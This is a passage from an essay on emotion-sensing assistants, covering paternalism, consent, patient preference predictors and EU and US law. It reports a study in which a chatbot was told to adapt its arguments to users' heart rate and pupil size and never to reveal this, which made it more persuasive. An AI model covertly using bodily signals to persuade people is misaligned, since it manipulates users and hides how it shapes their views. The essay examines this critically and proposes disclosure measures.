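Acting on what the wearer wants is harder to classify as paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry opens with a narrower account of paternalism, in which the person would prefer not to be treated this way. A wearer can want the call declined and still prefer to decline it themselves, and the inferred preferences discussed so far have covered only outcomes, not who decides. If the wearer is happy with both the outcome and the assistant making the decision, the assistant is being useful. If it has guessed wrong, it has made an ordinary mistake.

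*Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition of paternalism, under which acting for someone's good with indifference to their preferences can also count. By that standard, a wristband that dimmed the lights at every stress alert, without estimating whether the wearer wanted it to, could be paternalistic even on evenings when the wearer was pleased with the result.

Some milder interventions avoid much of the problem. Mill imagined a man about to cross a damaged bridge who cannot understand a warning. A soft paternalist would hold him back only to find out whether he knows about the danger, then let him cross if he does and still wants to. For a phone call, the equivalent is asking the user whether to decline it. A nudge changes how people encounter their options without removing any. Silencing the ringtone while leaving the call on the screen could be a nudge, but declining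 the call could not. Declining it also interferes with the sister, whom nobody is trying to protect. Dworkin calls interfering with more people than one protects impure paternalism.

### The case for acting

Choosing takes time and attention, and people often don't want to do it. *Choosing Not to Choose* (Sunstein, 2014) points out that many would rather leave decisions about their health or retirement to an institution they trust, and some would pay for this. They may be short of time, or know that they lack information or are prone to bias. An institution that makes them choose anyway overrides that wish, and may do so for their own good. *Forcing People To Choose Is Paternalistic* (Sunstein, 2017) argues that forced choices can badly compromise autonomy as well as welfare.

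An assistant that asks its wearer 50 questions a day could easily fail to respect their autonomy. Someone who bought it to have less to think about might feel that it had ignored the one preference they had made clear. In the privacy-assistant study, people became more willing to delegate as the number of imagined requests rose.

Sunstein argues that whether to insist on a choice depends largely on how burdensome it is to decide and how serious the errors are. Horvitz sets his thresholds by much the same comparison. But Sunstein's argument applies to people who have chosen not to choose, or would if asked. An assistant that has never asked can only guess whether the wearer is one of them. If it relies on a racing heart to conclude that the wearer would rather not answer questions, it is making another inference from the same weak evidence.

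Sunstein thinks asking preserves freedom as long as people can opt out of choosing and accept a default. A question such as "Dim the lights, or shall I decide from now on?" meets that condition, and the wearer may need to answer it only once.

A bolder argument is that acting on someone can make them more autonomous. Kiener and Douglas imagine NeuroGuard, a brain implant that detects the signs of an epileptic seizure and prevents it with electrical pulses. In one version, it detects that a student called Alex is studying for too long and stimulates his brain to give him a strong urge to rest. He finds the urge hard to resist, and without it he would often have kept working. Yet he wants to look after his health, and having fewer seizures leaves him freer to do what he values. Kiener and Douglas conclude that being hard to resist is only an imperfect sign that an influence threatens autonomy.

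The example works because it assumes that Alex already has the goal, that the device is right about the danger, and that seizures restrict his life so much that preventing them frees him. A wristband that mistakes a brisk climb upstairs for stress meets none of these conditions. *Wired Emotions* (Steinert and Friedrich, 2019), which discusses brain–computer interfaces that detect or influence emotion, notes that a device that shows people their own emotional state may help them gain some control over it. That would support autonomy, but it is biofeedback, which leaves the person to act.

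### The case against

If the assistant never made a mistake, it would decline exactly the calls the wearer would have declined. The remaining objection is that the wearer didn't make those decisions. Mill thought a person's own way of arranging their life is best "because it is his own mode", not because it is best in itself. Followers of Kant often hold that denying adults their own decisions, even mistaken ones, treats them merely as means to their own good.

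If a person's good includes being respected as someone who makes their own decisions, an intervention that calms them may still leave them worse off. In that case, measuring stress isn't enough to tell whether the assistant benefits its wearer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes this point about paternalism generally.

Acting on inferred preferences without asking seems to respect autonomy better in some decisions than in others. Few people express themselves through the brightness of a lamp, and nobody is insulted when a thermostat adjusts the heating without asking. Deciding whether to talk to a sister who calls at a bad time is different, because answering when one would rather not is part of how people look after a relationship, and an assistant cannot do that for them.

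People also can't hold back their bodily signals as they can their words. Steinert and Friedrich worry that affective brain–computer interfaces could detect states that a person doesn't wish to share, and a wristband could do the same. The assistant's response may then reveal the state to others. If the lights dim whenever a certain guest arrives, the guest may work out why. The wearer can take the wristband off, but that withholds every signal, including those they are happy to share.

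People may also lose practice at choosing. Steinert and Friedrich describe two products from a Japanese company, a camera that takes a picture whenever the wearer is emotionally engaged and headphones that pick music to suit the wearer's mood. Both give people less need to notice what they feel and consider whether to act on it. Steinert and Friedrich regard this kind of reflection as a crucial part of being a moral agent. They also imagine an apartment whose lights adjust to calm an angry occupant, and ask how much of the calming the occupant has done.

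In *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, Farina explains why interfering with emotions might threaten autonomy. On her account, autonomous people can check whether their motives fit their beliefs and desires. Some philosophers and psychologists think moral judgements are emotions, and that reasoning comes afterwards to justify them. Others think emotions help people reason by drawing attention to what they value. On either view, a system that can change someone's emotions can interfere with this check.

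Farina's title refers to a dilemma for anyone hoping that better technology will help. A system with too little information misreads people, but one that can recognise their emotions and predict what they will do next can also steer them. Greater accuracy therefore reduces errors without solving the problem of control, and may make that problem worse.

However, she is criticizing manipulation, and her main example is a recommender system that makes people angry to keep them on a platform. She accepts that a person who can't control an emotion might welcome a nudge away from it. Her argument applies to the wristband mainly when wearers don't know that it reads their emotions, don't know why, or would refuse if asked.

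Even welcome calming can interfere with a decision. Kiener and Douglas give the example of Robert, who has bipolar disorder and an implant that steadies his mood. He is offered a stressful job far from his family, friends and therapist. Each time he begins to feel anxious about it, the implant calms him, so he takes the job, and his health suffers. His anxiety was a reasonable response to the risk. Lights that dimmed whenever someone became anxious about an unpaid bill might have a similar effect, though surely a much weaker one.

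These arguments all rest on imagined cases or on products that researchers have not followed over time. One participant in the survey-help trial kept waiting for help that never came, which might be a sign of growing dependence. But people who hand over small decisions could also have more attention left for large ones. The trials described earlier were too short to establish whether either effect occurs.

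### Whether standing permission is enough

Standing permission seems to answer much of this. The wearer decides in advance and in words, and the assistant only carries out that decision. Kiener and Douglas's best example is Maya, who also has NeuroGuard. Its warnings cause her anxiety that is nearly as disabling as the seizures. After discussing the trade-offs with her doctors, she switches the device to a "Stealth Mode", in which it prevents seizures without telling her. She chose this arrangement, even though she doesn't approve each intervention.

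Kiener and Douglas distinguish type transparency, which is knowing what a device does in general, from token transparency, which is knowing about each intervention. They give priority to type transparency because people need it to refuse or stop a device, and would add token transparency only when it helps the person. They also allow some details to come later. An assistant could adjust the lights all evening without interrupting the wearer, then list the changes the next morning. It should report declined calls sooner, while the wearer can still call back.

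**How specific must permission be?** Maya allowed one kind of action for one purpose, and understood both. A wearer's permission would be as clear only if it named the action, the trigger and a limit, such as "After nine, if I'm stressed, you may dim the living-room lights by half." Even then, the wearer doesn't know how often the wristband will mistake something else for stress, and hasn't agreed to dimmer lights at every false alert. They could give better-informed permission after a trial week in which the assistant only recorded what it would have done.

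An early experiment suggests that explicit agreements reassure people a little. Reynolds and Picard, in *Affective Sensors, Privacy, and Ethical Contracts* (2004), had 64 people imagine music and news services that detected their emotions with a camera and a pressure-sensitive mouse. About half also read a contract stating who could see the data and how the service would use it. On a scale from 1 (privacy completely invaded) to 7 (completely respected), the average rating was 3.4 with a contract and 2.6 without. The two groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to use the services.

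The contract's effect is also less certain than it looks. Participants who read the contract were told to imagine that the service had kept to it for a month, so they may have been responding to the kept promise rather than to the contract itself. The reported test statistic also overstates the evidence, because it fits 256 independent answers, but the answers came from 64 people who each gave four related ratings, one per scenario.

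Permission may not cover actions the wearer did not foresee. Suppose the wearer lets the assistant decline work calls after nine, and an update then enables it to text the callers an excuse. The permission doesn't mention texting, though its purpose might cover it. If the assistant relies on that purpose, it is again guessing what the wearer wants. Kiener and Douglas point out that consent can lapse when someone loses the capacity to decide or when the situation changes enough to require new consent. A new ability seems to be such a change. If the wearer has let the assistant dim the lights, a new partner who likes bright rooms seems to be one too. It is safer to ask again unless the action does strictly less than the wearer allowed, such as dimming the lights by a quarter instead of half.

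When a signal conflicts with an earlier instruction, it can be a reason for the assistant to ask or to do less than the instruction permits, but it shouldn't be a reason to do more. Suppose the wearer has said that their sister's calls must always come through, but tonight their pulse jumps when her name appears. The phone should still ring, because they thought about the instruction and meant it, and a jump in pulse doesn't withdraw it, whether it comes from dread or delight. Now suppose they have told the assistant to decline work calls, but reach for the phone when one arrives. The assistant should hold off on declining it, because that leaves the decision with them.

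What the person says now would normally override both. Kiener and Douglas describe an exception, a pianist called Victor whose mood implant has dulled his passion for music. He decides to stop taking a drug that controls a tremor in his hand because he no longer cares whether he can play. He is competent and well informed, but the implant has changed the values behind his decision. Kiener and Douglas would have his doctors discuss the decision with him several times, or weaken or pause the implant while he decides. Another option is what they call meta-consent, in which he agrees before treatment on how to handle his later consent.

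Dimmer lights are unlikely to change anyone's values like this, and an assistant that took several conversations to switch off would be intolerable. But meta-consent could be useful in small ways. A wearer might say, "If I try to ring my ex after midnight, make me confirm it." The wearer would still make the final decision, after a pause they had asked for.

### Predicting what patients would choose

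Medical ethicists have worked for years on a harder version of the problem, in which a patient can't say what treatment they want. A relative or other surrogate then usually decides. Under the standard of substituted judgment, the surrogate should choose as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that the answer should determine what happens. Surrogates often find the task very stressful, and a systematic review found that they misjudged what patients wanted about a third of the time. Patients could leave instructions in an advance directive, but according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, most people never write one, and existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises.

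In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a statistical alternative, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that researchers would survey large numbers of people about hypothetical treatments and relate their answers to characteristics such as age, education and religion. The predictor would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would want. Critics replied that even an accurate estimate would fail to respect the patient, because it would be based on what similar people want rather than on the patient's own values.

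A personalized version is meant to answer them. It would use a language model fine-tuned (further trained) on material such as the patient's emails, medical records and interviews. The proposal drew 15 responses in one journal. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer these and other critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They want the predictor to advise surrogates and doctors, who would remain responsible for the decision. Some critics doubt this would work in practice, because families facing a dreadful choice may find it hard to resist a machine's apparently direct answer.

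Evidence on accuracy is still limited. Earp and colleagues had not finished a detailed prototype when they wrote. A related system, which used other machine-learning methods, was right up to 70.6 per cent of the time. Its developers, including two earlier critics of the proposal, Starke and Jox, describe this as equal to or better than typical estimates of surrogates' accuracy.

Earp and colleagues also cite software agents, built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people, that predicted those people's survey answers with a score of about 85 per cent. They suggest that this would be much more accurate than most surrogates. But the score is the agents' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, the agents would have predicted about $0.85\times0.80=68$ per cent correctly, which is roughly how often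 surrogates are right. The survey was also not about medical treatment.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if the patient's records contain statements that bear on the decision, the family and doctors should read those statements instead of relying on the personalized predictor, because fine-tuning loses who the patient was talking to, when, and whether they were joking. If the records contain nothing relevant, the model falls back on patterns in its general training data. It might link ordering Chinese food and watching horror films with refusing life support, then present its guess in the patient's own style. Marchegiani proposes a retriever that would find relevant statements and show them word for word, with dates and sources.

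The dilemma is slightly oversimplified. Marchegiani counts reflections on risk and religious values as relevant evidence, but a retriever leaves surrogates to work out what that evidence implies for a particular treatment, and surrogates' errors were the reason for building a predictor. The predictor and the retriever may also be more alike than they appear. Earp and colleagues suggest that their predictor could support its answer by citing an old email in which the patient said he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, and Marchegiani's retriever would ideally find the same email.

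Marchegiani's standard for evidence is difficult for the wristband to meet. She holds that a prediction respects someone's autonomy only if it draws on beliefs, values or commitments that they have expressed. Heart rate and sweating are data about the wearer, but the wearer has not expressed anything through them, so even a detector that predicted their choices perfectly would fall short. A message saying that they never want work calls on Fridays would meet the standard.

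Supporters must also decide what to predict. A patient with a morbid fear of needles might have refused an intravenous drug that served everything else they cared about. Earp and colleagues propose that the predictor identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have refused it. It would then predict what the patient would want on reflection rather than what they would choose. With an unconscious patient, this may be the best anyone can do. If an assistant did the same to someone who was awake and reaching for the phone, it would be weak paternalism.

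### People who cannot be asked and people who were not

The case for the predictor is that someone has to decide, the patient can't, and the alternative is a surrogate who is often wrong. None of this is true of the wearer on the sofa, who can say what they want in a second or two. For adults with the capacity to decide, *Paediatric Preference Prediction* states the usual principle of being guided by their wishes. An assistant that predicts those wishes instead of asking passes up better evidence that it could easily get.

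The difference also affects how well anyone can check the predictions. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ask an unconscious patient to confirm their earlier wishes. A patient who recovers may no longer think as they did before the illness. Researchers therefore test predictors on healthy people's answers to imagined cases. The wearer, by contrast, can usually say the same evening whether the assistant was right.

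Designers therefore can't defend unrequested action by pointing to patients who cannot speak. They need another reason, such as the burden of being asked or a permission the wearer has already given. It is odd that the proposal for unconscious patients keeps humans responsible and requires explicit consent to each type of data, while a wristband might act by itself for someone who is awake. Lower stakes explain some of the difference, at least when the wristband controls the lights.

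Some wearers do resemble the patient. If one collapses and doesn't respond, the assistant should act on the best available estimate of what that person would want, and few people would want it to wait for permission to call an ambulance. Someone asleep can't answer, but the assistant could have asked at bedtime. Severe panic might briefly leave a person unable to decide, but a stress alert is poor evidence of that.

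Predictions can also help people decide for themselves. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that a predictor could draft an advance directive while the person is still well enough to correct and approve it. The wristband's assistant could likewise propose rules for the wearer to correct and approve. If the wearer had turned down work calls on nine of the last ten evenings, it could ask whether to decline evening work calls from now on, and the wearer could agree or make an exception for one colleague.

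## Hidden adaptation, consent and the law

An assistant could also use the wearer's heart rate to choose how to argue with them, and they would be much less likely to notice this than dimmed lights. In *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026), Wei, Qu and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether this kind of hidden adaptation makes a chatbot more persuasive.

### An argument that adapts to the listener's body

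Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset with built-in sensors for heart rate and pupil size. Each held four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with a chatbot, on topics such as AI ethics or the cost of living. Participants chose topics on which they had a clear opinion, and the chatbot argued the opposite.

In two conversations, the chatbot's language model received figures showing how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during the latest turn, along with their resting averages. It also received instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither. Participants wore the same headset throughout, so they couldn't see any difference. After the second conversation, the experimenter told them that the chatbot would now read their signals. They then had one more conversation of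 each kind.

Before this disclosure, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 on a seven-point scale with sensing and 2.33 without it, a difference of 1.42 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across the whole study, their opinions shifted towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53 per cent) and 12 of 46 without it (26 per cent), and away from it in six conversations of each kind. Some of the movement towards the chatbot was probably unrelated to its arguments, because people who give a strong rating once tend to give a milder one the next time. But that should have affected both kinds of conversation equally.

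The size of the effect on opinions is uncertain. With sensing, opinions shifted an average of 0.57 points further towards the chatbot (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). Participants gave their new ratings straight after each conversation, so nobody knows whether the shifts lasted.

The chatbot also asked fewer questions with sensing. On average, 67.9 per cent of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 91.9 per cent without sensing, and conversations were slightly shorter. The shift from questions to assertions may be why people found the chatbot more persuasive with sensing, although the study did not test this.

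### What a sham signal would settle

Wei and colleagues switched the signals and the instructions on and off together, so either could have caused the effect. A model told to read someone's state and choose a tone might write more forcefully regardless of the signals it receives.

In a small test before the main study, four researchers judged whether replies adapted to the user's emotion, without knowing how each reply had been produced. They saw adaptation in 99.6 per cent of judgements when the model had both the signals and an instruction to use them, 15.1 per cent when it had only the instruction, and 2.8 per cent when it had only the signals. This suggests that the model needed some signal data to adapt visibly, though the data may not have had to be correct.

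A sham signal would separate these explanations: the model would get the same instructions, but with figures recorded from another person or from a different moment in the conversation. If people rated this version at about 3.75, the effect would come from the instructions and the mere presence of figures. If they rated it at about 2.33, the effect would come from information about the listener's own body. Removing the figures would be a weaker control, because the pre-test suggests the model would then mostly stop adapting.

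The choice of remedy depends on whether real signals make the chatbot more persuasive than sham ones. If they do, restricting access to them would reduce its influence. If sham signals work just as well, someone could switch off every sensor and still face an equally persuasive chatbot, so the remedy would have to control the hidden instructions.

The study provides weaker evidence about disclosure. After participants learned about the sensing, its advantage in persuasiveness fell from 1.42 to 0.33 points, and ratings dropped sharply between the second and third conversations. But disclosure always came at the halfway point, so fatigue or familiarity with the chatbot might explain part of the drop. Wei and colleagues found no corresponding change in how far opinions moved. People may rate a persuader lower once they know its methods and still be persuaded, though a study of 24 people could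 easily miss a moderate change.

The chatbot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. A current model might make better use of the signals, or its arguments might be so good without them that they would add little.

### Making adaptation visible and reversible

After the disclosure, one participant said, "I knew it was using my biosignal", but couldn't tell what the chatbot was doing with it. A notice at the start of a conversation doesn't show which replies it applies to. Wei and colleagues therefore propose a persistent indicator that appears whenever an agent has access to physiological data and shows when the data shape a reply. They recommend that it describe the flow of data rather than the inferred state. "Your heart rate is affecting this answer" can be accurate even when "You are anxious" would be wrong.

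They also propose a mode that turns off sensing but leaves the rest of the service available. Switching to it should remove both the signals and the instructions to act on them, because a model that keeps the instructions may go on guessing at the user's state. The user should be able to switch during a conversation, not only on a consent screen months earlier.

Their third proposal is a log of which signals the model received, when it received them and which instructions were active. For the wristband, the log should also list each action and let the user reverse it. A user can't undo having heard an argument, so a conversation log mainly helps people find out what happened. A chatbot could also offer to answer again without the signals, so the user can compare the two replies.

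These measures don't show whose interests the adaptation serves. The same stress alert could lead an assistant to dim the lights or to advertise a meditation subscription. Davis and Ruotsalo distinguish three uses of bodily data: the primary use, for which people provided it; secondary uses, which go beyond what people agreed to; and auxiliary uses, which combine it with other data. They imagine a news service that promises readers a healthier emotional mix of articles. The readers' signals would also reveal their private opinions, which the service could use to market products or politicians to them.

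The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, by law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher, describes a similar conflict in AI agents that shop for people. A retailer that controls such an agent can make it favour the retailer's own products, and customers may find this bias harder to detect than a salesperson's. The professors propose standard labels, checked by outside auditors, that show which affiliated sellers an agent favours. They also want a real off button for purchases with personal or political meaning, such as gifts.

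For bodily signals, a label alone would be too weak, because the customer would still have to work out how a racing heart had changed the offers on the screen. It would be better if software that receives stress estimates to adjust the lights had no technical means of passing them to software that ranks products or sets prices. A seller that wants the estimates should have to ask the customer for them separately, and refusing should not affect the lights.

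### Which systems the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has special rules for emotion recognition. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, describes an emotion recognition system as one for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from people's biometric data. Biometric data here means personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

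The AI Act's definition of biometric data is wider than the everyday sense, which suggests fingerprints and passport photographs. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) mention heartbeats, brain recordings and eye tracking as possible sources. Data protection law counts data as biometric only if they allow or confirm someone's unique identification, but the AI Act has no such condition. The Act covers a system that infers emotion from the rhythm of someone's typing, but not one that infers it from what they typed.

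The Act excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. The Act doesn't list stress among its example emotions or its physical states. The Commission's draft says that emotions and intentions should be understood broadly. It gives the example of a smartwatch that uses heart rate to detect moods such as sadness or boredom and suggests ways to feel better. A wristband that detects stress to calm its wearer is similar enough that its maker should probably assume the rules apply. The rules would not cover a wristband that detects only heat exhaustion.

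An inferred preference is harder to classify. If software concludes from a jump in pulse that the wearer is about to reject a call, it has inferred an intention. But a wearer can want a warmer room without intending to do anything, and the draft does not settle how to classify an inference about that kind of want.

The definition depends on what a system infers, so a mild action can face stricter rules than a drastic one. The draft's smartwatch counts as high-risk even though it only makes suggestions, and even if only the wearer sees the results. A car that detects drowsiness from the driver's eyes and posture, takes control and stops is not high-risk under this heading, because drowsiness is a physical state. Vehicle safety law covers the car separately, but the contrast shows that these rules were not designed around whether a system asks the user or acts without asking.

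### Bans, notices and high-risk duties

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts only systems intended for medical or safety reasons and has no exemption for employees who consent. *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, says that in the Commission's view the medical and safety exemption does not cover general wellbeing, so employers may not use emotion recognition to look for burnout or depression.

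A second ban covers manipulation. According to Bird & Bird's *AI & the Workplace*, it applies when a system uses subliminal or purposefully manipulative techniques, impairs people's ability to make an informed decision without their being aware of it, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot like the one in Wei and colleagues' experiment might meet the first two conditions, but a half-point shift in someone's opinion about the cost of living is probably not significant harm. The ban would be more relevant if a gambling site used the same method on someone already in debt.

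Where emotion recognition is legal, a deployer must tell people that the system is operating. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. According to the European Commission's guidelines (2026), people must receive the notice no later than their first exposure to the system. For example, a game could show a message before it starts, saying that it records the player's face to capture emotions. The AI Act does not require the notice to state the system's purpose, and giving notice does not make an otherwise unlawful use lawful. Deployers that fail to comply can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

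In the EU, a company therefore couldn't offer the hidden version of the persuasive chatbot. It could comply with this particular duty by announcing at the start that the chatbot reads emotions from heart rate and pupil size. Participants in the experiment received a similar announcement, but at least one still couldn't tell what the chatbot was doing with the data.

A separate rule requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says that the rule does not apply to systems that work only in the background. The rule would cover an assistant that talks with the wearer about the lights, unless it was obvious that the assistant was an AI. It probably would not cover one that dims the lights silently, although the wearer then has more need of an explanation.

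The Act generally classes emotion recognition systems that it does not ban as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, document the system, meet accuracy standards, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The Act exempts some systems that pose little risk, but not those that profile people, as a wristband that continually assesses its wearer's mood almost certainly does. *Recital 44*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the lawmakers' reasons for concern, including that emotion recognition is unreliable and that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The research on bodily signals described earlier supports that concern.

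These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards were late. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also adds two bans to the Act, on AI-generated intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material. It leaves the bans on manipulation and on emotion recognition at work and in education as they were. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, and the Commission's guidance give these dates:

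| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and on emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |

The classification of smartwatches could also change, because the guidelines on high-risk systems that the Commission published in May 2026 were a draft. In *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the news site heise online expected the example to cause discussion in the wearables industry.

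### Health data and automated decisions

The Omnibus confirms that the AI Act does not affect the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. For a consumer wristband, the most likely exception is the wearer's explicit consent. Months of heart rate recordings that software uses to estimate stress probably count as health data, although a recording from one run may reveal little about someone's health. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that Article 9 also covers data that reveal sensitive facts only indirectly, so a company can't avoid it by arguing that it only inferred the stress.

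Consent must be specific to a purpose, so a user who agrees to dimmer lights has not agreed to targeted advertising. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. When regulators judge whether consent was freely given, they must consider whether the company required data that the service didn't need. This gives some legal support to Wei and colleagues' proposal for a mode without sensing, at least when a chatbot can answer well without a pulse reading.

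Article 22 comes closest to a rule about acting without asking. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or similarly significant ones, such as the refusal of a loan. Exceptions include explicit consent, but people can then demand that a human review the decision. Dimming the lights clearly falls below this threshold, and so does declining most phone calls. Declining a hospital's call offering an earlier operation might meet it, but the assistant may not be able to identify such a call in advance.

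The GDPR therefore regulates how a company obtains and uses the wearer's data much more than it regulates whether the assistant asks before acting.

### Neural data in the United States and at UNESCO

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so protection depends largely on the state. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a written release before a company collects identifiers such as fingerprints, voiceprints or face scans, and lets people sue. It was written for identification and doesn't normally cover a pulse. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 is more relevant to the wristband because it covers vital signs and health information that a company infers from other data. It requires consent to collect them beyond what is necessary for a service the consumer has requested.

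Several states have added protection for neural data, but their definitions differ, so data from a wristband may be covered in one state and not in another. California and Colorado both amended their privacy laws in 2024 to cover measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system. California excludes information inferred from non-neural data, and Colorado's wording applies to data used or intended for identification. Connecticut's 2025 amendment covers only the central nervous system, meaning the brain and spinal cord. Montana's 2025 law covers both systems but excludes downstream physical effects such as pupil dilation and breathing rate.

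Most of these definitions cover an EEG headset, but it is less clear whether they cover a sensor that measures sweating. The nerves that drive the sweat glands belong to the peripheral nervous system, so a company could describe skin conductance either as a measurement of nerve activity or as a physical effect of it. Connecticut's definition of neural data would exclude it either way. An assistant that declines a call because of sweat affects its wearer just as much as one that declines it because of brain waves, so a law about mental privacy would cover such cases more consistently if it applied to inferences about mental states, whatever the sensor.

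UNESCO took roughly that approach in its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025. The recommendation covers brain recordings and other data that someone could use to infer mental states. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. It is not binding, so it protects a wearer only where governments write its principles into law.

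### The wristband at home, at work and in a shop

The main rules apply to different steps between the signal and the action:

| Rule | Collecting the signal | Inferring the state | Acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: ban at work and in education | Not directly | Bans inferring emotions, with medical and safety exceptions | Not directly |
| AI Act: duty to inform | Not directly | Deployer must say that the system is operating | No |
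| AI Act: high-risk duties, from December 2027 | Quality of the data used to build the system | Accuracy and documentation | Logs and human oversight |
| AI Act: manipulation ban | No | No | Bans manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm |
| GDPR: health data | Usually explicit consent | Covers inferred health data too | Limits use to stated purposes |
| GDPR: automated decisions | No | No | Only legal or similarly significant effects |
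| US state neural data laws | Consent or a right to limit use, depending on the state | Often excluded if the data are not neural | Limits some uses and sharing |

**At home**, the wearer uses the wristband for personal purposes, so they are not a deployer under the AI Act and have no duty under it to inform anyone. The company that runs the software might be a deployer if it operates the system on its own servers, but this is less clear if everything runs on the wearer's phone. Under the GDPR, a company that receives the data must explain what it uses them for and will usually need explicit consent. If the data never leave the phone, the company may not be processing them. That is good for privacy, but it removes much of the law's influence over what the assistant does.

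Once the company has consent, neither law generally requires the assistant to ask before it dims the lights or declines the sister's call. From December 2027, the high-risk duties will require logs and some form of human oversight, but not necessarily approval of each action. Until then, whether the assistant asks first depends mostly on its designers and on the permissions they let the wearer set.

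**At work**, the same function is probably illegal. An employer who hands out wristbands that dim the office lights when staff feel stressed is inferring emotions in a workplace, and wanting to make them more comfortable is neither a medical nor a safety reason. The employer could use the same sensors to detect heat exhaustion or a driver's fatigue, because these are physical states. It would still have to comply with data protection law, and employees' consent is often invalid under that law because they can't easily refuse. An employee's own wristband is different as long as the employer has no part in it, but the use is no longer purely personal if the employer starts to collect the stress scores.

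**In a shop**, the ban on emotion recognition doesn't apply to customers. Suppose the wearer connects the wristband to a shoe shop's app, which offers a ten-minute discount whenever their pulse rises in front of a display. The shop is a deployer, so since August 2026 it has had to tell customers that it uses emotion recognition. The GDPR requires the shop to state its purpose and, if the pulse readings are health data, usually to obtain explicit consent. Customers also have an absolute right to object to the use of their data for direct marketing. From December 2027, the app will also have to meet the high-risk requirements.

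If the shop does all this, the AI Act's ban on manipulation is unlikely to stop it, because buying an unnecessary pair of shoes seldom causes significant harm. EU consumer law might still forbid the offer as an unfair commercial practice, depending on what the shop told customers and how much pressure it applied. The shop would also need separate permission to use the wearer's pulse to sell them shoes, because they had earlier consented only to dimmer lights.
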